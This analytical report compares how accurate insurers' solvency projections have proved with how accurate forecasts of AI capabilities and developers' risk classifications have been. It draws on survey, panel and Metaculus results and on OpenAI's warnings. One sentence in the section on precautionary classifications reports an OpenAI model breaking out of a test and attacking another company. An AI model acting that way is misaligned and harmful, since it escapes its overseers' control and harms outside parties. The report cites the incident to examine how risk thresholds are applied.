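Developers have reasons to err in both directions. Forecasting a late date lets them put off spending on safeguards and makes a pause seem unnecessary. Forecasting an early date can make the company look further ahead than it is, and lets it point out that it gave a warning if something goes wrong. Anthropic's prospectus shows why early dates are tempting in documents for investors. A very wide range protects the developer whatever happens. The IAASB standard is useful here because it requires management to make clear how it chose the ends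 of a range and not to choose them in a biased or misleading way.

The two temptations don't necessarily cancel out, because they apply to different documents. An early date helps the company in the prospectus, which investors read, while a late date helps it in the unredacted Framework, which the AI Office reads. A company could bias both dates without any single reader noticing. The evidence that developers do this is circumstantial, because it shows who gains from which date but not that anyone has filed a dishonest one.

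The argument that liability, reputation and supervision keep firms honest is fairly convincing for insurers. The same supervisor reads a new ORSA every year or two, so an insurer that is always five points too optimistic will eventually stand out. The supervisor can then act, and the directors who approved the figures are often still at the company.

The restraints on developers are newer and looser. The Commission can fine them, and EU law protects whistleblowers, so an engineer who knows that the filed date contradicts the real training schedule can report it. Signatories must also keep a changelog of how and why they updated the Framework, which makes it harder to move a date quietly. But the AI Office has to keep what it receives confidential, so a bad estimate may never damage the company's reputation. The developer can also say that its plans changed. Above all, crossings are rare.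 An insurer that skews its figures can expect them to be compared with its accounts within a year, but a developer that forecasts a crossing in 2030 may not have to answer for the date until the people who wrote it have left.

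## How accurate have insurers' forward-looking figures proved?

There is little public evidence on how accurate ORSA projections are. The reports are generally confidential, and a search found no published studies comparing multi-year ORSA projections with actual results. There is indirect evidence on parts of the calculation, such as business plans, claims reserves and the one-year SCR. It suggests that optimistic plans and inadequate reserves have caused more trouble than rare catastrophes.

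A projection made under stress can miss because the base case was wrong, because the insurer miscalculated the effect of the stress, or because something happened that it hadn't tested. The invented home and motor insurer projected a ratio of 108% after a storm and a market fall in year two. Suppose both happen at exactly the size it tested, but the ratio is 96%, with own funds of €117 million instead of €132 million. Of the €15 million difference, €4 million went on everyday claims that the business plan had underestimated, which is a base-case error. Another €6 million is a loss that the insurer wrongly expected its reinsurer to pay, which is an error in the stress calculation. The last €5 million is the cost of a court ruling that none of its scenarios included.

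### Business plans at Lloyd's of London

The most direct evidence on the base case comes from Lloyd's of London, a market where separately managed syndicates sell insurance. Each syndicate files a business forecast. According to Lloyd's *SBF returns instructions*, the market's central body uses this forecast when it approves business plans and in its capital processes. An optimistic plan can therefore affect capital as well as sales targets.

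Lloyd's has compared the profits in syndicates' plans with the profits they later made. The comparison produced "striking evidence of over-optimism", according to Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's says syndicate business plans 'overly optimistic'*, which cites an internal report. This is stronger evidence than one insurer's bad year, because honest mistakes by many separate planners should partly cancel out. But it doesn't show how wrong the syndicates' capital projections were, because a syndicate can miss its profit target by selling less than planned, which also reduces the capital it needs.

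Comparisons like this also depend on which years they cover. Suppose a syndicate has a 10% chance each year of a €50 million catastrophe and correctly budgets €5 million a year for it. On average, it will beat its plan by €5 million in nine years out of ten and miss it by €45 million in the other. Over three years without a catastrophe, the correct plan looks too pessimistic, while a plan that budgets nothing for catastrophes looks exactly right.

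### Errors in loss reserves

Even the starting point of a projection is partly an estimate. An insurer may still be paying for a serious road accident 15 years later, so it sets aside a loss reserve and corrects it as it learns more. The usual way to measure the error is to wait several years and calculate

shortfall = claims paid since + reserve still needed − original reserve

If an insurer set aside €200 million, has since paid €170 million and still needs €40 million, the original reserve was €10 million too low.

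A shortfall of that size would cost the invented insurer €7.5 million after tax relief at 25% and lower its year-three ratio from 133% to 127%. The insurer faces a larger danger because it used the same claims data to price its new policies. If claims on those policies also cost 5% more than planned, it would lose about another €17 million after tax by year three, and the ratio would fall to about 114%.

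Reserves can be too high as well as too low, and Lloyd's results for 2016 show signs of both. Intelligent Insurer's *Underwriting losses prompt Lloyd's chief financial officer to take action* reports that every class of business would have made an underwriting loss without releases from earlier years' reserves. Syndicates had therefore set aside more than they needed for some older claims, or at least thought so when they released the money. An insurer can also release too much to improve the current year's profit, and the shortfall then appears later.

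Motor insurance did particularly badly, with claims and expenses equal to 109.3% of premiums. One reason was a severe cut in the Ogden rate, the discount rate that UK courts use to convert an injured person's future losses into a lump sum. For example, a loss of £10,000 a year for 40 years is worth about £274,000 at a rate of 2% and £400,000 at 0%. An insurer that predicted every accident correctly could therefore still have greatly underestimated the cost of its most serious injury claims.

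### Insurers that failed or nearly failed

EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018) covers 180 cases from 31 European countries between 1999 and 2016, and gives some idea of how often reserve errors become dangerous. For each case, the national supervisor ranked up to five causes by importance. Insufficient technical provisions were the key problem in 27 cases, or 15%. They were also the most common primary cause among non-life insurers, at 20%. Among life insurers, the most common primary cause was a lack of competence among managers and staff, at 17%, followed by poor investment decisions or mismatched assets and liabilities, at 12%.

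EIOPA also quotes a much higher figure from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which attributed 45% of property and casualty insurers' failures and serious difficulties between 1969 and 2014 to deficient reserves and inadequate pricing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the higher one includes pricing errors and excludes life insurers.

Catastrophes came near the bottom of EIOPA's list of causes, which is a reason to spend at least as much effort on the base case as on extreme scenarios. But supervisors used their judgement to identify the causes, and a moderate storm may be enough to make an insurer with thin reserves fail.

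The database can't show whether the SCR's 0.5% is right. That would require a failure rate, calculated from every failure and the number of insurers at risk each year. EIOPA initially asked each country for only its five most economically significant cases and largely let supervisors choose them. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021) extends the collection to 219 cases up to 2020, most of them from before Solvency II. Even if every SCR is correct, in a market of 2,000 insurers that each hold exactly their SCR, about ten a year could lose more than that amount.

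The 2018 report also ranks early warning signs, with low or deteriorating capital first and significant divergence from budgets and business plans 17th. This ranking doesn't prove that missed plans are a weak warning. Low capital was bound to rank highly because EIOPA counts a breach of solvency requirements as one sign of a near miss, and supervisors chose the warning signs with hindsight. Judging how useful missed plans are as a warning would require data on how often healthy insurers miss theirs.

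### The SCR compared with actual changes in own funds

The SCR may be conservative, at least at some large insurers. *A first look back* (Korn and Stahl, 2023) compared the SCR of a large German insurer with changes in its own funds, using 28 quarterly figures from 2016 to the third quarter of 2022. On a logarithmic scale, own funds grew by an average of 6.2% a year, with a standard deviation of 7.5%. The insurer's share price was about three times as volatile.

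If those changes follow a normal distribution, the loss that has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year is

1 − e^(0.062 − 2.58 × 0.075) ≈ 12%

of own funds. The insurer's SCR in the third quarter of 2021 was about 39% of its own funds, or roughly three times as much. Korn and Stahl found similar results for other insurers, including users of the standard formula. In a shorter article for practitioners, Korn and Stahl, in *Backtesting the Solvency II SCR*, give a lower estimate, with the internal model's SCR about twice what the movements in own funds would justify. They call their study the first of its kind. Stahl works for the insurer Talanx, and insurers would benefit from lower capital requirements.

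The factor of three is much less certain than it looks. Seven years of data can show how own funds behave in ordinary quarters, but they may behave very differently in a 1-in-200 loss. On the fitted curve, a loss as large as the SCR would occur less than once in 50,000 years. No insurer is likely to be that safe, so the curve probably understates extreme losses. The figures also include the insurer's own responses, since managers who see losses coming can reduce risk before the quarter ends.

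This test covers the one-year SCR, not the multi-year projection. If the SCR is too high, an insurer with a ratio of 133% is safer than the ratio indicates. A projected ratio of 133% can still be accurate, because the actual ratio in year three will use the same SCR rules.

### What supervisors found missing from ORSAs

Supervisors' reviews provide more evidence about which risks insurers considered than about how accurate their figures were. EIOPA (2017) collected the observations of 31 national supervisors on the first ORSAs under Solvency II, up to the end of 2016. Most insurers looked far enough ahead, but their risk assessments sometimes omitted potential risks, and many of the assessments had no clear link to the insurer's business model. EIOPA wanted insurers to examine operational, emerging and cyber risks more closely, and to run better stress tests, with several major events at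 once and realistic management actions.

Some ORSA reports did not compare the insurer's own risks with the assumptions behind the SCR, although Article 45 requires this. Other insurers relied too heavily on the standard formula to work out their overall solvency needs. Boards did not seem fully involved and so did not challenge crucial parts of the work, and most made strategic decisions that did not reflect the results.

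The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Feedback Document* (2016) reports that most of the ORSAs submitted did not provide enough evidence of board involvement. Better minutes might solve that problem without making the projections more accurate. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Authority publishes findings of ORSA thematic review* (2024) describes a questionnaire to 93 non-life insurers and a closer look at ten. The topics it lists include forecast horizons, stress tests and board oversight, but not the accuracy of earlier projections.

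The Central Bank of Ireland requires the head of an insurer's actuarial function to give an opinion on whether the ORSA's financial projections are appropriate. The consultancy Milliman (2024) thinks this rule has probably led boards to discuss the base case more. The opinion is a judgement made before the results are known, so it can catch an unreasonable assumption but not a reasonable one that turns out wrong.

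Insurers also struggle to extend their ORSAs beyond short horizons, which another consultancy, iason, attributes to limits in their modelling and planning.

### The shocks of 2020 and 2022

The 2020 pandemic and the 2022 rises in inflation and interest rates were real stresses that could show whether insurers had tested the right scenarios. Outsiders can't check this directly because they don't have access to the ORSA reports that insurers filed beforehand.

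Results at Lloyd's suggest that the base case was not the main problem in 2020. Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's 2020* reports that 64% of syndicates made an underwriting loss that year. Yet the cost of routine claims fell by 5.4 percentage points relative to premiums. Even excluding two new syndicates, the gap between the best and worst syndicates' combined ratios (claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums) was 213.5 points, compared with 111 points in 2019.

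Strategy&'s *Lloyd's of London discipline delivers results* reports that Lloyd's expected the pandemic to cost it £3 billion after reinsurance. The consultancy accepts that many syndicates could fairly blame the pandemic for a poor 2020, but argues that they may have more control over their long-run results than people had thought.

An insurer could have tested a pandemic scenario and still have missed most of its losses. A scenario based on a sharp rise in deaths would have covered life insurance claims but not claims for cancelled events or businesses closed by government order. A supervisor who checked only whether the word "pandemic" appeared in the ORSA would have judged that insurer too favourably. The same check could have led the supervisor to judge a motor insurer too harshly, since it might not have tested a pandemic but then paid fewer claims because people stayed at home.

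The shock of 2022 combined unexpectedly high claims costs with rising interest rates, which an insurer might have tested separately. Suppose a motor insurer has €300 million of bonds and reserves of €200 million, which it will pay out in two years on average. If repair costs end up 5% higher than it assumed, it needs another €10 million. If interest rates rise by two percentage points, the bonds might lose €18 million while the present value of its original reserves falls by about €8 million, for a net loss of €10 million. Together, the two changes cost about €20 million, twice the loss the insurer would have found by testing only the rise in interest rates.

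A life insurer with liabilities much longer than its bonds could gain from the 2022 rise in interest rates. If it had tested only falling rates, because those had been its main worry for years, its solvency ratio could have improved even though none of its scenarios included a rise. A healthy ratio after 2022 is therefore weak evidence that an insurer had chosen good scenarios.

The large insurers in the EU's 2024 stress test had an overall solvency ratio of 221.8% at the start of the test, so as a group they came through both episodes with plenty of capital. The German insurer's own funds were also fairly stable over a period that includes the pandemic and most of 2022. This is good evidence that these insurers could absorb the losses, but not that they had projected them.

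### A capital test that missed the American housing crash

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, examines a capital stress test outside insurance that failed publicly. The test applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies that buy or guarantee home loans made by other lenders. From 2002, their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of stressed house prices and interest rates, plus 30% for other risks. Prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting this standard was "effectively zero".

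Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. In September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion.

OFHEO would have badly underestimated the losses even with a perfect forecast of the housing market. Frame and colleagues tested the stress calculation separately from the choice of scenario by putting actual house prices and interest rates into OFHEO's model for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The model predicted that only about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

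The model's errors arose mainly because OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, a borrower with a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one with a loan for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have roughly halved the errors after 2006. Adding unemployment and local house prices would have reduced them further, but credit scores made little difference.

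OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with almost 18% in the actual crash. The scenario also had prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are at increasing risk of default. Frame and colleagues criticise the early rise but not the size of the fall, since a test severe enough to rule out every failure might not be worthwhile.

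They then calculated when the test would have shown that these mortgages needed more capital than the legal minimum of 0.45%:

| Model | OFHEO's house-price path | Actual path after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

Fixing either fault alone would have given OFHEO less than a year's warning before the rescue, and fixing both would have given it about two years. No one in 2006 could have known the actual path, but OFHEO could have chosen an equally severe one.

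The test had another flaw that neither change would have fixed. It assumed that the companies would add no new mortgages to those already on their books. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 couldn't have included them. Even the improved model implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible.

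The case applies only partly to insurers. In an ORSA, the insurer projects new business and chooses its own scenarios, so it can avoid two of OFHEO's mistakes. Many insurers also have a wider mix of risks than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which depended on American house prices. Investors assumed that the government backed the two companies, which gave the companies less reason to manage their risks well. OFHEO was short of money and politically weak. It also interpreted the law as requiring it to publish every equation, which made the model cumbersome to change and let the companies take risks that it didn't capture.

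The closest parallel in insurance is the standard formula for the SCR. Its parameters are public, the same for every insurer that uses it, and slow to change. Some euro-area interest rates were below zero for years before 2022, but insurers will not have to allow for negative rates in the formula until January 2027. EIOPA found some insurers copying the standard formula into their ORSAs, which also carries over any outdated parameters.

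## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities proved?

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than ORSA projections because many are public. Most forecasts with known results concern test scores. A few concern the risk levels that developers announce, and hardly any concern actual harm. None is a timeline estimate under the Code of Practice, and no developer appears to have published an estimated date, now past, for reaching one of its own tiers.

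The closest comparable forecast from a developer is Anthropic's, though it is much broader. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, a date that has not yet arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%, using the paper's own definition of powerful AI. Redwood gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but would have preferred a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

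### Test scores one year ahead

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, about what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
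| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did well overall. They expected large gains and got the size roughly right on four of the five tests, but their forecast for the fifth was too high. This record slightly overstates their skill, because some of them answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, soon after the survey opened. The announcement raised the starting scores to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

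Respondents did worst on Cybench, the test closest to a dangerous ability, where their forecasts were 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and found two likely reasons. Some hadn't extended the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores, so they misjudged what companies would disclose rather than what AI could do.

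Fewer than 40% of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five tests, 81% of these ranges contained the result. The forecasters therefore appear very well calibrated, but the evidence comes from five events rather than several hundred, because everyone who forecast a test was predicting the same result.

Most experts underestimated progress, but Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, reports in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated it on almost every test except FrontierMath. She then predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's tasks would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. The same forecaster may overestimate progress one year and underestimate it the next, so a supervisor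 can't simply add six months to all of that person's dates.

### Panels that expected slower progress

Forecasts over several years have done much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of their 172 questions that now have answers. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI went on to achieve:

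| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

It is fairer to count the four outcomes as one large surprise than as four separate ones, because faster progress in language models helped to bring about all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. The forecasters overestimated how fast green hydrogen would get cheaper, so they weren't biased towards slow progress in every field.

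Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the group's answers improved accuracy a lot, but the medians still did not beat the trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules, so the result may not hold for AI alone. Supervisors could still reasonably ask a developer that submits an elaborate estimate how and why it differs from a straight trend line.

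Experts have also been too cautious over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started with 339 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In November and December 2025, the institute asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

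The experts' forecast did miss, but by less than it sounds. A reader noted in a comment under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The record is also the best score among many models, which makes a lucky result more likely. But the experts were asked to forecast the record, so a lucky score still counts against their forecast.

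The AI Digest's forecasters probably did better partly because of who they were. Most came from its own followers, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Forecasters who expect fast progress will score well in a year when it happens. But those who expected such machines by 2030 scored no better than the rest.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Forecasts in two biology studies were wrong by a wide margin, in opposite directions. In the first, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses. Most expected this after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports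 that o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute established this with SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test.

Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*. The experts may have misjudged AI or overestimated how well their colleagues would do.

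For the second study, the institute asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks, including growing human cells and producing a harmless type of virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the AI models available in summer 2025, some without their biological safeguards.

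The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, while virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

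With about 77 people in each group, those rates correspond to five successes without AI and four with it. A true rate of 27% would almost never produce only four successes, so 27% was much too high. But the counts are far too small to show that AI made no difference.

The date when models reach a capability tier can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the tier is defined by a written test or by practical help. A developer's models would have reached its biology tier by April 2025 if the tier depended on the virology test. If the tier instead required proof that novices do better in the laboratory, equally capable models might not have reached it that summer. A forecaster could predict one of these dates correctly and be wrong about the other by years.

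### The pace of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of its authors, have since graded it by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. If a development that takes six months in the scenario takes nine in reality, the pace is 67%.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The errors vary a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

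The overall figure depends heavily on how the authors combine the results. They averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative about the pace of progress. That is a sensible reason, but they chose the method after seeing the results.

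A similar problem arises because the curve printed in the original publication contained a mistake. Time horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model that matches the scenario's dates. The forecast for time horizons was therefore about right if the model run counts as the forecast, but too fast if the printed curve does.

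In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a co-author graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo uses about 75%. Progress may have sped up, but part of the rise could come from their dropping some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slow. The scenario's section on mid-2026 was less accurate than the one before it. For instance, it has China merging its AI projects into one national effort, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors see no sign of that.

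*AI 2027* describes one possible future, and when it came out Lifland's median date for AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace therefore doesn't mean that its authors' own forecasts were a third too fast.

### Dates that moved later on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts of events. In early 2025, the median forecast for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was April 2030. By March 2026 it was September 2032, according to the Longterm Wiki's copy of the page. Between August and October 2025, the median for an easier milestone, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), moved from April 2027 to October 2027.

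It is tempting to conclude that the forecasters had been too optimistic and were correcting themselves. But a median date moves later even if nobody learns anything except that the event hasn't happened yet. In early 2025, users gave the first general AI system a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. Suppose 15 percentage points of that fell before March 2026. Once March arrived without such a system, 85 points were left, and the new median should be the date by which the old forecast reached

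15% + 85%/2 = 57.5%

Linear interpolation between April 2030 and April 2038 gives about September 2032, which matches the median. The passage of time alone could therefore explain the whole shift, although the 15 points are an assumption and the users had also changed in the meantime.

The same correction applies to a developer's timeline estimate. Suppose a developer gives a 30% chance of crossing a tier within a year, and the year passes without a crossing. If the developer then keeps the same median date, it must have seen something that made an early crossing more likely, and it should be able to explain what.

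### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI has warned several times that its models might soon reach a higher risk level under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy. The warnings refer to two levels, High and the more severe Critical. These levels are separate from the three tiers in the document OpenAI wrote for the Code.

| OpenAI's warning | What it did next | Interval |
|---|---|---|
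| 18 June 2025: it expects upcoming models to reach High in biology | July 2025: rates ChatGPT Agent as High | Six weeks at most |
| 10 December 2025: it is planning as though each new model could reach High in cyber | 5 February 2026: treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 57 days |
| 7 August 2026: it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra is at Critical in cyber | 1 September 2026: classifies Astra as Critical | 25 days |

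All three warnings came before the classification, and the first two were public before the model was released. This notice is useful to organizations that have to prepare, such as hospitals and software companies, but it is very little evidence of whether OpenAI could make a good forecast a year ahead.

One reason is that the warnings had no deadline, like Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold. In an interview accompanying OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach High (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological*, 2025). Fortune (2025) gives the timing as "soon". The warning about cyber-attacks didn't include a date either (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose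 "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

OpenAI also knew things that a forecaster a year earlier could not. It was probably already testing ChatGPT Agent when it issued the first warning. Before the second, its models' scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, as OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) shows. By the August 2026 warning, Astra already existed and OpenAI was still working out its capabilities, so that warning was not a forecast.

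Classifications were also frequent enough to make vague warnings look accurate. Someone who predicted every day from the end of July 2025 to the end of August 2026 that OpenAI would announce a new level in biology or cyber within eight months would have been right every time, without knowing anything about AI. Measuring OpenAI's forecasting skill would require warnings with dates and probabilities, including any that did not come true.

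### Forecasts of official risk levels

A few outside forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels can be scored. The AI Digest asked 421 respondents whether the levels in four areas would rise during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% to the same rise in autonomy, and 30% to a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises occurred. The fourth question, on persuasion, cannot be scored because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

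One way to score these answers is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Lower is better. The median answers score

((1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.30)² + (1 − 0.65)²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who had said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. These results don't show that forecasters have any skill here, though three questions are too few to rule it out. The same people had forecast test scores well.

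The only forecasts with actual dates come from a single Metaculus user. On Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025), which opened in July 2025, that user expected OpenAI to report the High level on 20 April 2026 and the Critical level on 23 April 2027. OpenAI announced High about two and a half months before the forecast date and Critical almost eight months before. The matching question on biology, Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025), also has a single forecaster, who expected High in April 2026, about nine months after OpenAI reported it.

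These are the closest public equivalents to a timeline estimate that can now be checked. All three dates were too late, but guesses by one or two people are too few to establish a track record. On Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025), a larger group of 45 forecasters expected OpenAI to report the High level in December 2028, so their accuracy won't be known for some time unless OpenAI reports it early.

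Some of these questions may never have a clear answer. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached or* (2025) covers two numbered levels for AI research, and its two forecasters expected them in August 2027 and February 2028. Anthropic has reworded its thresholds since then, so someone will have to decide whether its November 2026 announcement counts.

### Why a precautionary classification isn't proof

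A company can classify a model as dangerous without knowing that it is. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a safety report on a biology model, uses typical wording when it says the company is "treating this launch as High capability". The classification of GPT-5.3-Codex was also a precaution.

This is often the right decision. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, M the cost of missing it, and F the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Treating the model as dangerous is cheaper on average if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

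p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the company should act once the probability that a model has the dangerous ability exceeds 10%. Suppose it releases four models at three-month intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 40% and 80%. It should classify the second model as High, but the ability is not more likely than not to be present until the fourth model, six months later. A forecaster who predicted that the ability would arrive with the fourth model would appear six months too late if judged by the classification date, even though the forecast might have been right.

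Something like this may have happened in biology. Many of the AI Digest's forecasters thought a High classification unlikely because they doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI concludes that they were wrong and that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the threshold, but the classification alone doesn't establish that. In the summer when OpenAI first announced a High classification, a trial by Active Site found no significant benefit to novices from the AI models of the time. The trial doesn't prove the forecasters right, because it covered only some of the steps, and OpenAI's definition at the time of the forecast referred to people with basic training in the field rather than novices.

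A classification can also come too late. In July 2026, while OpenAI still rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High in cyber, one of its models broke out of a test and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if this "doesn't cross the line into Critical", OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. The article adds that Critical may require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI first announced a Critical rating in September, for a different model, so if Wildeford was right, a model had reached that level at least five weeks earlier.

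So a forecast of an official level is partly a forecast of how cautious a company will be. The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with its expert panel. It asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

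### Forecasts of harm

Forecasts of serious harm have almost no track record and will not have one soon. In the institute's first biology study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test.

Waiting won't show which figure is right, for the same reason that ten years without a severe loss hardly test an insurer's SCR. A supervisor that initially found both figures equally credible would need about 114 years without an epidemic before the lower one became four times as credible as the higher.

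A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate significantly with their views of long-term risks. Parry and colleagues found something similar when they asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% across the whole group and 0.18% among those who had best predicted the laboratory trial. In both groups, some people's estimates differed from these medians by a factor of ten or more.

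The two biology studies are also hard to reconcile. By April 2025 AI had matched the top team on the virology test. If the first panel's reasoning was right, that should have raised the risk to 1.5%, yet the second panel still estimated 0.3% when the institute surveyed it later. The panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But a developer that uses such surveys to decide how much harm a tier represents could get answers that differ by a factor of five depending on whom it asks.

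## How does a supervisor check an insurer's projection against what happened?

An insurer that projects its capital for the end of next year must publish the actual figure a few months after that date. The supervisor can then compare the two and use the insurer's other filings to find out which assumptions were wrong. Stress results are harder to check because the storm or crash in the scenario usually doesn't happen.

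### The supervisor's evidence

The ORSA supervisory report gives the insurer's results, methods and main assumptions. Under Article 312 of the 2015 regulation, as first adopted, the insurer had to send the report within two weeks of finishing the assessment. A short deadline makes it fairer to compare the projection with what happened, because the insurer can't wait to see how the year is going before it files.

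The insurer also keeps its own record of each assessment. EIOPA expects this record to be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the work. It should list and justify the assumptions, explain how the insurer assessed uncertainty in its data, and describe how the board challenged the results. The supervisor may have to ask for the record, but it is the best place to find out whether the actuaries or the sales director set an assumption about claims.

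The supervisor can find the actual figures for own funds and the SCR in the insurer's regular quantitative returns. The audited accounts add premiums, claims, expenses, tax and dividends, although accounting profit can differ from the change in own funds. The next ORSA shows whether the insurer changed its assumptions after a projection turned out wrong.

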